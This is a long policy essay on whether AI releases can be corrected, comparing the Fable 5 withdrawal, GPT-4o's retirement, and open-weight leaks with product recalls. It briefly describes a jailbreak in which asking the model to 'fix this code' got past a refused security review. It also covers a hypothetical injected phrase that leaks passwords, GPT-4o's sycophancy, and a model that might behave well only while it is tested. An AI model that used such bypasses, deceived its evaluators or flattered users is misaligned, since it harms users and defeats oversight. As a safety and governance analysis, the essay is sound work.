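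The two sides disagree about whether the government warned Anthropic. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign that it considered the export of Fable a security threat. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), however, an official says the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. On this account, the withdrawal was partly meant to give the government time to do this.

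Anthropic describes the repair in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its engineers trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to recognise the technique Amazon had reported. By the company's account, the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the user instead. The government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nearly 19 days after it went offline.

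The repair shows how a hosted provider can deal with a bypass that is already public. Forrester's *Total Recall* relays an account of the bypass from Katie Moussouris, a security expert. Fable refused a request to review some code for security issues but accepted a request to "fix this code", after which the user still had to do several steps by hand. Anyone could read this account and try the method, but after 1 July it would rarely have worked. The repair also made Fable block more harmless requests during routine programming.

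It is less clear how much danger the withdrawal prevented. Anthropic tested other models on the same task and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the open-weight developer Moonshot AI, could produce the one working demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the government may have worried about broader jailbreaks that nobody had yet found. But if the tests were sound, anyone who wanted to do what Amazon's researchers had done could have used another model.

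The suspension probably did little harm to most businesses. Forrester judged that few had built anything important on a three-day-old model. Security teams had more to lose. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) describes an open letter in which roughly 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the order. They argued that it disarmed defenders while the Chinese company Zhipu AI filled the gap with its own model, GLM-5.2. Both judgements were made during the suspension, and neither is a measurement of its effects.

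The episode is good evidence that a provider can withdraw even a leading model within hours, but weaker evidence that a provider would choose to. Anthropic acted under threat of civil and criminal penalties, and objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow jailbreak. Under its own procedures, Anthropic would almost certainly have kept Fable online while it worked on a fix. The legal basis for forcing the withdrawal is also uncertain. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

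The same order would have achieved far less if Fable 5's weights had been open. If people had downloaded the model as often as they download gpt-oss-120b, about 100,000 times a day, they would have downloaded it about 300,000 times before the letter arrived. The government could have stopped Anthropic from supplying more copies, but the new classifier would have protected nobody from the existing ones, because users could have run them without it.

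### When people depend on a model

Fable 5 was easy to withdraw partly because it was new. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about two earlier chatbots. Microsoft withdrew Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive messages, and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days because it made things up. Neither had been around long enough for many people to build on it. O'Brien and colleagues expect companies to become less willing to withdraw models as more customers rely on them.

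For example, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Most users lost access to it the same day. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought it back as an option. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

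Some protesters missed GPT-4o as a tool, and others as a companion. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025. About 13% described dependence on GPT-4o for work or similar tasks. One user had relied on it as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden disappearance "a huge blow". About 27% expressed an emotional attachment, and 6% expressed both. Many people also objected to having no choice in the matter. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show why the most vocal users were upset but not how common such feelings were.

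Wu collected a much larger set of 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Users who wanted to keep GPT-4o cited the value they had built up over long use and doubted that newer models could adequately replace it. Wu concludes that a newer version does not necessarily replace an older one for users. This matters for safety because a provider that withdraws a faulty model usually offers another in its place. If the substitute behaves differently, some users will experience the change as a loss even if the substitute scores higher on benchmarks.

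OpenAI (2026) reported that by January 2026 only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure probably understates the model's importance to those who could choose it, since OpenAI had restored it for paying customers and most users do not pay. A small share of users was also enough for an organised campaign. The #keep4o movement called the model's retirement "a calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026).

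Even then, OpenAI did not withdraw the model completely. It removed one version from its API four days later but, as Wu notes, continued to offer developers a fixed version from November 2024. A provider may sell the same model through an app, an API and several cloud companies, so withdrawing it from one can leave it available through the others.

OpenAI presented the retirement mainly as a product decision that would let it concentrate on the models most people used. There was also a safety concern. In April 2025 OpenAI had rolled back an update that made the model flatter users, and it later listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can influence them to oppose its retirement. If that is right, the fault that gives a provider reason to withdraw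 a model also makes it harder to withdraw. The posts are consistent with this, but they cannot show how many users became attached because of the model's faults and how many just found it useful.

Businesses come to depend on a particular model because they write prompts that suit it, check for its typical mistakes and connect it to other software. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that when GPT-5 arrived, some users complained that it had broken their professional routines. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, the company now lets organisations keep some older models for a limited period if their work relies on them. That is sensible for a routine retirement, but if a model had a dangerous fault, extending access would prolong the risk.

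Users' dependence on a model can change whether its provider should withdraw it. Suppose a fault in a hosted model will cause $20 million of harm before the provider can repair it. In the model's first week, withdrawing it would cost users $1 million, so the provider should withdraw it. Two years later, thousands of companies use the model and withdrawal would cost them $100 million. The provider could still switch it off in an hour, but that would cause more harm than it prevented. If customers had tested fallbacks that reduced the cost to $10 million, withdrawal would again be the better choice.

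The provider may not make that comparison fairly, because it loses revenue and customers if it withdraws a model, while other people suffer most of the harm if the model stays available. O'Brien and colleagues add that a cautious company may lose business to competitors who leave similar models running. They suggest that regulation, industry standards or financial incentives may be necessary to correct this.

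Customers can reduce their dependence on a model. During the Fable suspension, the advisory firm Gartner told companies not to trust Anthropic's automatic switch to weaker models. It advised them to decide which tasks could tolerate a substitute, pause the rest and rank every affected process by factors such as its importance and its reliance on the model. DesignRush's *Fable 5 Shutdown Exposes Every Agency's AI Blind Spot* cites a survey by the investment firm a16z in which 81% of large companies ran three or more families of models. But a company may use one for programming and another for customer service without ever having tried to swap them.

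Forrester also advised companies to explore running models on their own machines, where no provider or government could switch them off. This makes sense for each company, but it is worse for public safety because nobody can withdraw a model run this way, whereas a provider can still withdraw a model it hosts, even if doing so is hard.

### Leaked weights, copied outputs and old models

Some cases do not fit neatly into either column of the table. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted them on the web forum 4chan as a BitTorrent download. Meta asked some websites to remove copies, but the files had already spread widely.

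Meta had not published LLaMA for everyone, yet the leaked copies became as hard to retrieve as those of an open-weight model. Copies cannot be recalled once people outside the developer's control hold them, whatever the developer intended. The lack of a licence might have deterred a large company from using the leaked files, but it would hardly have deterred a criminal. The same could happen to any hosted model if someone stole its weights. A developer that calls its hosted model reversible is therefore assuming that its security will hold, and this assumption becomes riskier with each partner that receives a copy.

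A leak can affect other companies' models. *Deployment corrections* describes a scenario in which people use a leaked model to invent attacks on a rival company's hosted model faster than the rival can block them. The rival has to take its model offline until it has used the leaked one to train better defences. As far as the public record shows, nothing on this scale has happened.

The outputs of a hosted model can also outlast it. Soon after the LLaMA leak, researchers at Stanford University made a model called Alpaca by fine-tuning the smallest version of LLaMA on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. They had generated these examples with one of OpenAI's hosted models, text-davinci-003, for less than $500. In their own small comparison, Alpaca did about as well as OpenAI's model. Alpaca was an academic project, but a commercial rival could also train a model on another model's outputs,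 a method developers call distillation.

OpenAI stopped offering text-davinci-003 in January 2024. It had never given out the weights, so there were no copies to retrieve, and OpenAI had completely undone the release by the first two tests in the definition. But Stanford had published the 52,000 examples it generated with the model, and nobody could take back what other models had learned from them. Even a hosted release with perfect security is therefore not fully reversible by the third test, knowledge and methods.

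Distillation is still a much smaller loss of control than a leak. The new model learns only what the examples show, and the provider can make further copying harder. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5 as a Mythos Class AI Model* (2026) notes that when prompts looked like distillation, Fable 5 passed them to a weaker model. But a rival can still train an open-weight model on outputs it has already collected, which would put some of the hosted model's abilities into copies that nobody can recall.

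The irreversibility of a release is a reason for care only when the model could do significant harm, and many published models could not. Suppose a developer published a small language model in 2020. It wrote clumsy paragraphs, better models soon replaced it, and almost nobody has run it for years. Its release is as irreversible as that of Kimi K3.1 Pro, since anyone with an old hard drive may still have the weights. But this hardly matters, because a person who wanted to misuse a model would choose a newer one.

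The developer should not assume that an old model is no longer in use, though. A factory might keep it inside a machine for a decade, along with any faults it has. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a model can also become more capable long after release as people find new ways to use it, such as connecting it to software tools or letting it work in a loop as an agent. A provider that hosts the model can restrict those uses, but the developer of the 2020 model could do little except publish a warning.

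## Product recalls and how much they recover

Makers of physical products also discover faults after release, and they can respond with a withdrawal or a recall. In a withdrawal, the maker stops further supply, for instance by clearing unsold stock from shops. In a recall, the maker tries to get back, repair or disable units that users already have. Some governments have measured recall results for years, and their figures give a rough idea of how much a maker can correct after a release.

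### The steps of a recall

A recall has five steps:

1. Detect the defect.
2. Identify the affected units, usually by model, batch or serial number.
3. Reach the people who own them.
4. Offer a remedy, such as a repair, a replacement or a refund.
5. Confirm that the owner has used the remedy.

A recall can miss units at every step, so the share recovered is the product of the success rates at each step. Suppose a company has sold 10,000 electric heaters with a wire that can overheat. It has contact details for 40% of the buyers, 75% of those buyers read its message, and 60% of the readers send the heater back. The company recovers 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 18% of the heaters, or 1,800. Even if every reader returned the heater, the company would recover only 30%.

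A recall often begins only after people get hurt. *Safe at Home 2025* (2025), a report by the American consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, linked 869 injuries to products that companies recalled in 2024, up from 549 the year before. The group suspects that some injuries happened because companies took months or years to announce a recall, or because owners never heard about it.

### Vehicle recalls

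Cars are unusually easy to recall because governments keep a register of who owns them. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), write to the owners within 60 days and offer a free remedy. It then reports its progress every quarter for two years and annually for three more. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) measures the result with this formula:

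completion rate = vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable) × 100

A recalled vehicle counts as remedied if a dealer repairs it, or inspects it and finds that it needs no repair. Suppose a manufacturer recalls 100,000 cars, of which 5,000 have been exported or scrapped. Dealers repair 60,000 and find nothing wrong with another 3,000. The completion rate leaves out the exported and scrapped cars, so it is 63,000 ÷ 95,000, or 66%, and 32,000 cars that may have the fault are still on the road.

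The rate depends on which cars are excluded. Manufacturers also tell NHTSA how many owners they could not reach. If the manufacturer in the example excluded 10,000 cars for that reason, its rate would rise to 74% with no additional repairs. NHTSA cannot independently check the numbers of repairs or exclusions that manufacturers report.

The 2025 study covers 3,297 recalls of cars and other light vehicles between 2010 and 2022. By the fifth quarterly report, the major manufacturers had remedied 61% of the vehicles. The rate ranged from 52% for recalls issued in 2015 to 69% for those issued in 2022.

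NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) has newer figures, which also include heavy vehicles and buses. It gives separate averages for child seats, tyres and other equipment:

| Year of recall | Vehicles | Child seats | Tyres | Other equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 61.5% | 7.9% | 8.6% | 19.7% |
| 2022 | 72.6% | 9.7% | 5.3% | 39.7% |
| 2023 | 67.0% | 20.6% | 12.3% | 27.1% |
| 2024 | 73.4% | 57.3% | 12.3% | 25.4% |

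NHTSA attributes the gap between vehicles and the other products mainly to ownership records. Most drivers register their cars with a state, so a manufacturer can find a car's current owner even after a resale. Nobody has to register a child seat, so the manufacturer may have no way to trace a parent who buys one second-hand.

The 2024 figures are probably too high. NHTSA counts a recall only after five quarters of reports, unless the manufacturer finishes sooner, so many of the slower 2024 recalls could not yet have qualified when the agency published the averages in March 2026. The jump for child seats needs particular caution, because child seats and tyres together accounted for only 14 recalls that year, and one successful recall could change the average a lot.

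Completion rates also fall sharply as vehicles age. In NHTSA's 2025 study, manufacturers remedied 84.1% of vehicles in recalls where the oldest was no more than three years old. The rate was almost certainly 62.6% for vehicles aged four to nine and 34.2% for those aged ten or more. One table reverses these two labels, but the rest of the study shows completion falling with age. Owners of new cars visit dealers for servicing and warranty repairs, and the dealers usually know how to contact them. Later owners go to dealers less often.

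Recalls also recover fewer vehicles when the remedy is delayed. A manufacturer could expect to complete about 80% of a recall if it told owners within 60 days that a remedy was available, but only about 50% if they had to wait more than a year. The difference may partly reflect the kinds of fault that take a long time to fix, but NHTSA also suspects that owners lose patience when they ask for a repair and the dealer has no parts. Long waits are more common in large recalls. Between 2021 and 2025, 79% of vehicle recalls had a final remedy within two months, but those recalls covered only 53% of the recalled vehicles.

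Some of the cars in the Takata airbag recalls were up to 20 years old, and there were too few replacement parts for the huge number of vehicles. Mercedes-Benz completed 70.2% of its other recalls between 2010 and 2022 but only 12.2% of its Takata recalls. NHTSA eventually coordinated the supply of parts across manufacturers so that the most dangerous cars got them first. Completion rates for Takata recalls have improved significantly since 2018, which the agency credits to that programme, more outreach and incentives for owners. A recall that starts badly can therefore improve, as long as the manufacturer can keep contacting the owners.

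### Household products

Most household goods have no register of owners. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees their recall, analysed 865 closed cases and presented the results at its *Recall Effectiveness Workshop* (2017). Companies had corrected about 65% of the products overall, but only about 6% of those that consumers already had. The presentation dated the cases to fiscal years 2013 to 2016, but Williams's later summary, *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (2018), starts the period in 2014.

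The overall figure is much higher because it includes stock that companies had not yet sold. Suppose the heater company has another 15,000 heaters in warehouses and shops and recovers all of them. With the 1,800 that customers return, it has recovered 16,800 out of 25,000, a completion rate of 67%, but 8,200 of the 10,000 heaters in people's homes are still there. An open-weight model has no unsold stock, so the consumer-level figure is the relevant comparison.

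When a company could show that it was able to contact all or nearly all of its customers by email, post or telephone, consumers responded for about 50% of the products, compared with about 6% when it relied on a press release. This comparison probably overstates the effect of direct contact, because companies with good customer records may sell different goods from those without. Two of the most successful recalls involved personal emergency transmitters, which people use to call for help. The companies knew who had them, and the owners had an obvious reason to want one that worked.

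Consumers also responded less often to recalls of cheaper products, since few people will post a $10 toy back to its maker even if the maker pays the postage. They responded for 4% of products that cost less than $20 and about 32% of those that cost $10,000 or more.

Newer figures are incomplete. *Recall Reality* (2024), by the safety advocacy group Kids In Danger, examined children's products recalled in 2022. The group requested progress reports on 96 recalls and received enough data for 34. In those 34, companies had recovered an average of 22% of the products that consumers held, with results ranging from 0% to 100%. Companies had blocked the release of data for many of the largest recalls, including one of 2.2 million baby rockers, so the 22% is weak evidence that recalls have improved since CPSC's study.

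Response rates are often low in other countries too. The OECD's *product recalls* page reports rates as low as 3% in some jurisdictions. According to the European Commission's *Recall process from A-Z* (2021), companies generally recover a small share of recalled products because consumers either don't know about the recall or see the announcement and do nothing.

The completion rate is an imperfect measure of safety. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), a review by the US Congress's audit office, criticised the agency (CPSC) for using it as the only measure of whether recalls worked. A parent who hears that a toy from a fast-food meal is dangerous may just throw it away, which removes the hazard, but the toy still counts as uncorrected. The rate can also overstate safety because, as CPSC's presenter explained, companies know how many people asked for a repair kit but not how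 many fitted it. GAO also found that a quarter of companies had sent fewer than half of the required monthly progress reports.

The OECD's *Policy guidance on maximising product recall effectiveness* (Burdon and Gupta, 2020) suggests also counting the products that people throw away and the injuries that happen after a recall. The second measure is closer to the purpose of a recall. In three of the cases CPSC studied, people died after the recall announcement. Ann Marie Buerkle, then the agency's acting chairman, told the workshop that the most effective way to prevent injuries was to keep unsafe products off the market.

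### Over-the-air repair

Some recalls do not require the owner to take the product anywhere. In an over-the-air repair, the maker sends new software to the product wirelessly. This can fix software faults and sometimes work around a fault in a physical part.

Over-the-air repairs are now common for cars. NHTSA counted 6.8 million vehicles in 2024 recalls that manufacturers fixed wholly or partly this way, and 4.4 million in 2025 recalls, equal to about 15% of all vehicles recalled that year. GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2024) recommended that NHTSA regularly update its research on why owners respond to recalls, partly because this technology could change the reasons. NHTSA had not finished doing so by January 2026.

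Over-the-air recalls can reach very high completion rates. In NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* for 2025, Tesla's five largest recalls, which covered almost 1.9 million cars, had reached completion rates of 96.5% to 99.7% after eight quarters. Its seven smallest had reached 69% to 89%. The list does not show which repairs Tesla made over the air, but the largest recall, for windows that could pinch a passenger, needed only a software update.

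Software probably explains much of Tesla's results, though other manufacturers have done well without it. Toyota, which does not appear in NHTSA's count of over-the-air recalls, completed between 90.7% and 98.7% of each of its nine recalls on the same list. Those nine recalls covered fewer than half a million vehicles in total. NHTSA also warns against comparing manufacturers, because their recalls involve different faults and vehicles of different ages.

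A car counts as remedied once it has the update, even if the update doesn't work. In February 2022 Tesla recalled about 579,000 cars because a feature called Boombox could play sounds that drowned out the warning noise for pedestrians. The update disabled Boombox while someone was driving. In April Tesla recalled about 595,000 cars because the feature still worked when the car moved under remote control. In December 2023 it recalled just over two million cars to add safeguards to its Autopilot driver-assistance system. The following April, after crashes involving cars that had received that update, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether it was adequate.

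These cases show a limitation of over-the-air repair but also its main advantage, which is that a manufacturer can fix a faulty correction by sending another update to the same cars, without asking a million owners to visit a dealer twice. The plan-do-check-act cycle can then work much as it does in a factory, even though the cars have already left it.

Three conditions make this possible. The car must be connected at least occasionally. The manufacturer must be able to identify the car, so that it can send the right software and see whether the car has installed it. The manufacturer must also have authority to change the car, which in practice means the car accepts the manufacturer's updates and the owner either agrees to them or cannot easily prevent them.

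If any of these conditions is not met, the manufacturer must use an ordinary recall. Burdon and Gupta therefore advise companies to keep other methods available for consumers who are not connected. They also mention that the same powers could be used more drastically, to switch off a dangerous product remotely. A hosted AI model meets all three conditions even more easily than a car does.

### Applying the steps to an open-weight model

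Suppose a developer publishes an open-weight model that companies use to sort their email. People download it 500,000 times. Six months later a researcher discovers that a particular phrase in an incoming message makes the model forward passwords to the sender. The developer wants to recall the model.

The first step, detection, has gone fairly well. The researcher could test the weights without asking permission, and the developer can reproduce the fault on its own copy. But the fault was found only because someone happened to look. A car manufacturer receives warranty claims and crash reports, whereas this developer never sees the messages its model reads. A company whose passwords have leaked may not realise that the model was responsible.

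Anyone who holds an exact copy of the faulty file can easily identify it if the developer publishes the file's fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from the file's contents. A fine-tuned version of the model will have a different fingerprint but may still respond to the phrase. Takata's airbags caused a similar complication because they were in many manufacturers' cars, but each manufacturer knew which of its cars had them. Nobody has a complete list of the models that people have built from this one.

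The third step, reaching the owners, mostly fails. Like IBM with Granite, the developer can write to the customers it knows but has to rely on a public warning for everyone else, which is closer to CPSC's press releases than to its direct notices. The response might well be better than 6%, since professional users often follow security news and have good reason to protect their passwords, but there is no good evidence on how much better.

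A corrected model is easier to supply than a new airbag. Once the developer has trained it, publishing it costs little, and there can be no shortage of parts. Installing it may still be a lot of work. A company that has fine-tuned the old version has to fine-tune the new one and retest its email system, which could take weeks. Some companies will decide that the fault is unlikely to affect them and keep the old version.

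The developer cannot complete the last step, confirmation, except for the few users who report back. It cannot even estimate a completion rate, because it does not know how many copies the 500,000 downloads represent. One company may have downloaded the model 50 times, and another may have put a single download on 1,000 machines. Nor can the developer work out from downloads of the corrected version how many people have stopped using the old one. Taking the faulty model off download sites would only be a withdrawal, because it would not remove the copies people already have.

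Over-the-air repair would not help much either. The computers that run a model are often online, but the developer does not know which computers they are, and their owners have no obligation to let the developer change anything on them. The developer could supply the model inside a program that updates itself, but people could take the weights out and run them with other software. However, a recall could partly succeed when the model is inside another company's product, such as a phone app, if that company chose to act.

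### Where the comparison breaks down

Physical products wear out, so the number of faulty cars falls as owners scrap them, even if nobody responds to a recall. NHTSA's formula removes those scrapped cars from the total. People may lose interest in an old AI model, but its weights do not deteriorate, so any copy they keep will work as well as it did when it was released and will still have the fault.

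The owner of a faulty heater cannot copy it, so if the company recovers 9,900 of its 10,000 heaters, at most 100 remain, and that number can only fall. Even if a developer somehow persuaded people to delete 99% of the copies of a faulty model, anyone with one of the remaining copies could publish it again. A high completion rate would still reduce harm to the people who had deleted or replaced their copies, but it would not limit how many faulty copies existed the next week.

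The most important difference between recalling a product and recalling an AI model is that some users may want to keep the model's fault. Most product recalls protect the product's owners or their families, who generally do not want to keep the fault. The email model is similar, since its users do not want to lose their passwords. But if a model's fault is that it gives competent help with designing a biological weapon, someone who wants that help has a strong reason to keep the old version, even though ordinary users would lose little by replacing it.

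In such a case, even an excellent completion rate could be misleading. For example, there might be one million copies of the model, 20 of which belong to people who intend to use it for an attack. If 99% of all holders replaced their copies, 10,000 would remain, almost certainly including those 20. The recall would have one of the highest completion rates ever by the measure NHTSA uses for cars, but it would have prevented hardly any of the harm.

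## The argument that the cycle fails without correction

The plan-do-check-act cycle leaves room for mistakes. An organisation can release something imperfect, watch how it performs and put right whatever goes wrong. If it cannot put a released item right, it loses one of the main protections that the cycle offers. The resulting argument has four premises:

1. Checks before release miss some serious faults.
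2. The cycle limits the harm from a missed fault by correcting the item that has it.
3. A developer cannot correct open weights after publishing them.
4. Some missed faults would do grave harm before the developer's next version made any difference.

Therefore, the cycle does not adequately limit the harm from such releases.

Someone who accepts the argument can still think that the cycle is useful and that the benefits of publishing a particular model's weights outweigh the risks. But they need some way other than later correction to protect against a grave fault that the developer missed.

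### How correction limits harm

A simple formula shows how much depends on correction. Suppose a model has a fault that does harm at a steady rate of *h* per month. The developer detects the fault after *D* months, and people use the model for *L* months in total. On detecting the fault, the developer corrects a share *c* of the copies. The total harm, *H*, is:

H = h(D + (1 − c)(L − D))

Every copy has the fault for the first *D* months. For the remaining *L − D* months, only the uncorrected share has it.

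Suppose the fault does one unit of harm per month, the developer detects it after two months, and people use the model for three years. These numbers are illustrative.

| Share of copies corrected | Total harm | Harm avoided by detecting the fault a month sooner |
|---|---|---|
| All (c = 1), the most that the provider of a hosted model could achieve | 2 | 1 |
| 73% (c = 0.73), about what US vehicle recalls achieve in a good year | 11.2 | 0.73 |
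| None (c = 0), the worst case for open weights | 36 | 0 |

Rearranging the formula as H = h(cD + (1 − c)L) gives the last column. Each month taken off *D* reduces the harm by c × h. If *c* is zero, the harm is h × L no matter when the developer finds the fault, so monitoring alone does not reduce the harm from that release.

The formula simplifies real releases, in which use of a model usually rises and then falls, and corrections take time. It also treats every copy as equally harmful, although the few uncorrected copies may do most of the harm. A public warning could increase harm if criminals learn from it what to try, or reduce harm if people use it to protect themselves. The formula also leaves out the model's benefits and anything the developer learns for its next model.

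How long a fault lasts also matters when the harm is a single event. If a fault creates a 1% chance of a catastrophe each month, the chance is about 2% over two months and 30% over 36 months.

### Faults that testing missed

There is good evidence that checks before release miss serious faults. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the April 2025 update to GPT-4o had passed several checks, including automated tests, safety evaluations, hands-on sessions with expert testers and a trial with a small number of users. The automated test results generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. Some of the experts felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), and it released the update.

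OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and had noticed a problem by Sunday. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many people could have encountered the fault even in those few days.

The trial probably failed for a reason that could affect other developers. OpenAI thinks one cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The trial also measured whether users liked the model, so it was a poor way to detect a fault that many users would like. A developer that runs more tests of the same kind may keep missing the same fault.

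O'Brien and colleagues give several reasons why assessments before release will not identify every catastrophic risk. The methods are immature, and a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to test them all. Some problems appear only when a model interacts with other systems or when criminals find an unexpected use for it, and other harms develop slowly. A deceptive model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well until the test is over.

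These reasons apply to both hosted and open-weight models. They do not show how often checks fail, because the public rarely hears about faults that developers fix before release. But the argument requires only that some serious faults get past the checks, and the GPT-4o case alone is strong evidence that some do.

### Correction in theory and practice

Many proposals for governing AI rely on correction after release. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026), for example, proposes a loop in which monitoring a deployed system leads to changes in its data, training and deployment, and calls the result "continuous self-correction". *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), on upgrading robots and similar systems, is more explicit about what this requires. It treats an upgrade as reversible by an operator, and lists the lack of a way to reverse it as one of five ways such governance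 can fail.

Hosting a model lets its provider correct faults in it. The formula's best case also requires the provider to make those corrections, which it may not do. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a side-channel attack on language models, which uses indirect clues such as the size and timing of encrypted messages. The researchers told 28 providers about the weakness in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI dealt with it in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. By November, other providers had declined to fix it, and several had not replied despite repeated messages.

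Repairing the model itself is also difficult. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr et al., 2026) compares language models with ordinary software, where most security repairs change only a few lines of code. A developer can fine-tune a model to remove a weakness, or use "unlearning" methods meant to erase particular knowledge, but neither is reliable, and sometimes they only make the weakness harder to find. Only retraining the model from scratch is certain to work, and that is too expensive to do after every discovery. The provider of a hosted model can often avoid retraining by restoring an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or by adding a filter, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The developer of an open-weight model can offer users the same fixes but, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, cannot guarantee that they will adopt them.

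The claim that a developer cannot correct open weights is therefore true only in the sense that the developer needs other people's cooperation to do so, and some copies do get corrected. For most faults, *c* will be between zero and one, and no one can measure it.

### Grave harm before the next version

The claim that some missed faults would do grave harm is partly a prediction. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. A year later, Buytaert (2026), the founder of the open-source web software Drupal, wrote in *Responsibility follows control* that he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model made mass-casualty harm much easier, although he thought one eventually would.

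Harm can be grave without being catastrophic. Casper and colleagues report that offenders already use altered image models to make synthetic child sexual abuse material. These offenders would have no reason to switch to a new model that strongly resisted such use.

The lack of a catastrophe so far is less reassuring if catastrophes take time to develop. Liski and Salanié (2026) model this problem mathematically in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*. In their model, pushing some quantity to a level nobody has tried before may set off a catastrophe after a random delay. A past experiment might therefore have already set one off, even though nothing has visibly gone wrong. Their examples are pandemics and climate change, but something similar could happen with AI if a group took a year or two to turn a model's advice into a weapon.

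Suppose there is a 10% chance that a newly published model gives someone enough help to carry out an attack. If it does, there is a 50% chance that the attack happens within a year. A year without an attack is evidence of safety, but it only lowers the chance that one is still coming from 10% to about 5%. If the model were hosted, the provider could still reduce the remaining risk, for instance by adding a filter for the dangerous advice.

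### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described a more general version of this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but do not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow".

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, uses Collingridge's example of the car to explain the problem. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the effects of cars on air quality or the problem of lead in petrol. Decades later the effects were obvious, but by then so much else depended on cars that changing them meant changing many other things. Collingridge called this process entrenchment.

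Hosted AI models can also become entrenched, as OpenAI found when it tried to retire GPT-4o, but a provider usually has some time in which it can both observe a model in use and change it fairly easily. A developer that publishes weights has no such period, because it loses control of the copies on the day of release, just as evidence from widespread use starts to arrive. Cars, by comparison, took decades to become entrenched.

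This timing matters because people often discover a technology's risks by using it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies Collingridge's dilemma to generative AI and cites the observation that many of its risks became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely. If the developer of an open-weight model needs such evidence to recognise a grave fault, the evidence will come too late for the developer to correct the copies.

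*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. He doubted that anyone could predict the effects of a new technology well, so he recommended making decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people could discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and that its harm would be small and easy to eliminate. Publishing weights may help people discover mistakes, because outside researchers can examine the model freely, but it makes the harm difficult to eliminate. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, explain that he used "control cost" for the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. With open weights, the developer cannot completely remedy a mistake, however much it spends.

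Croy raises a serious objection to this advice. Keeping a decision correctable has drawbacks, and whether they are worth accepting depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. Nobody can know that in advance if the effects of a new technology are unpredictable, and the mistakes might turn out to be trivial. A developer that hosts a model to keep control of it denies hospitals, researchers and small companies the benefits of having the weights. That sacrifice makes sense only if the developer has some reason to expect a grave fault, so Collingridge's dilemma is not by itself a reason to withhold every model.

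Croy replies that knowledge comes in degrees, and developers usually have some. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, supports this with evidence from environmental and safety regulation. A new technology often does harm in familiar ways. Regulators do not need to understand every detail of a new engine to know what its exhaust will do, so they can act early. Similarly, AI developers know, for example, that people will fine-tune away a model's safeguards, and they can test for the consequences before publishing the model.

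But the same article identifies "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" as one of the hardest kinds of risk to manage, which describes general-purpose AI models well. It also attributes the good safety records of nuclear power and aviation partly to conditions that open-weight models lack. A small number of competent organisations run nuclear plants and can build in several layers of protection, whereas anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model. In many other industries, regulation lagged behind the harm and then caught up, but the article warns that this counts as success only if nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime.

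### Learning across releases

A defender of management standards can reply that the cycle governs an organisation, not a single product. An organisation that learns from a fault will make better models later, even if it can do nothing about the model it has already released.

A developer can still learn from a release it cannot withdraw, and this is a substantial benefit. After OpenAI withdrew a faulty version of GPT-4o, it said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, allow problems with a model's behaviour to block a launch and sometimes run an additional trial with volunteers. It could have learned the same lessons and made the same changes if it had published the weights and been unable to withdraw that version.

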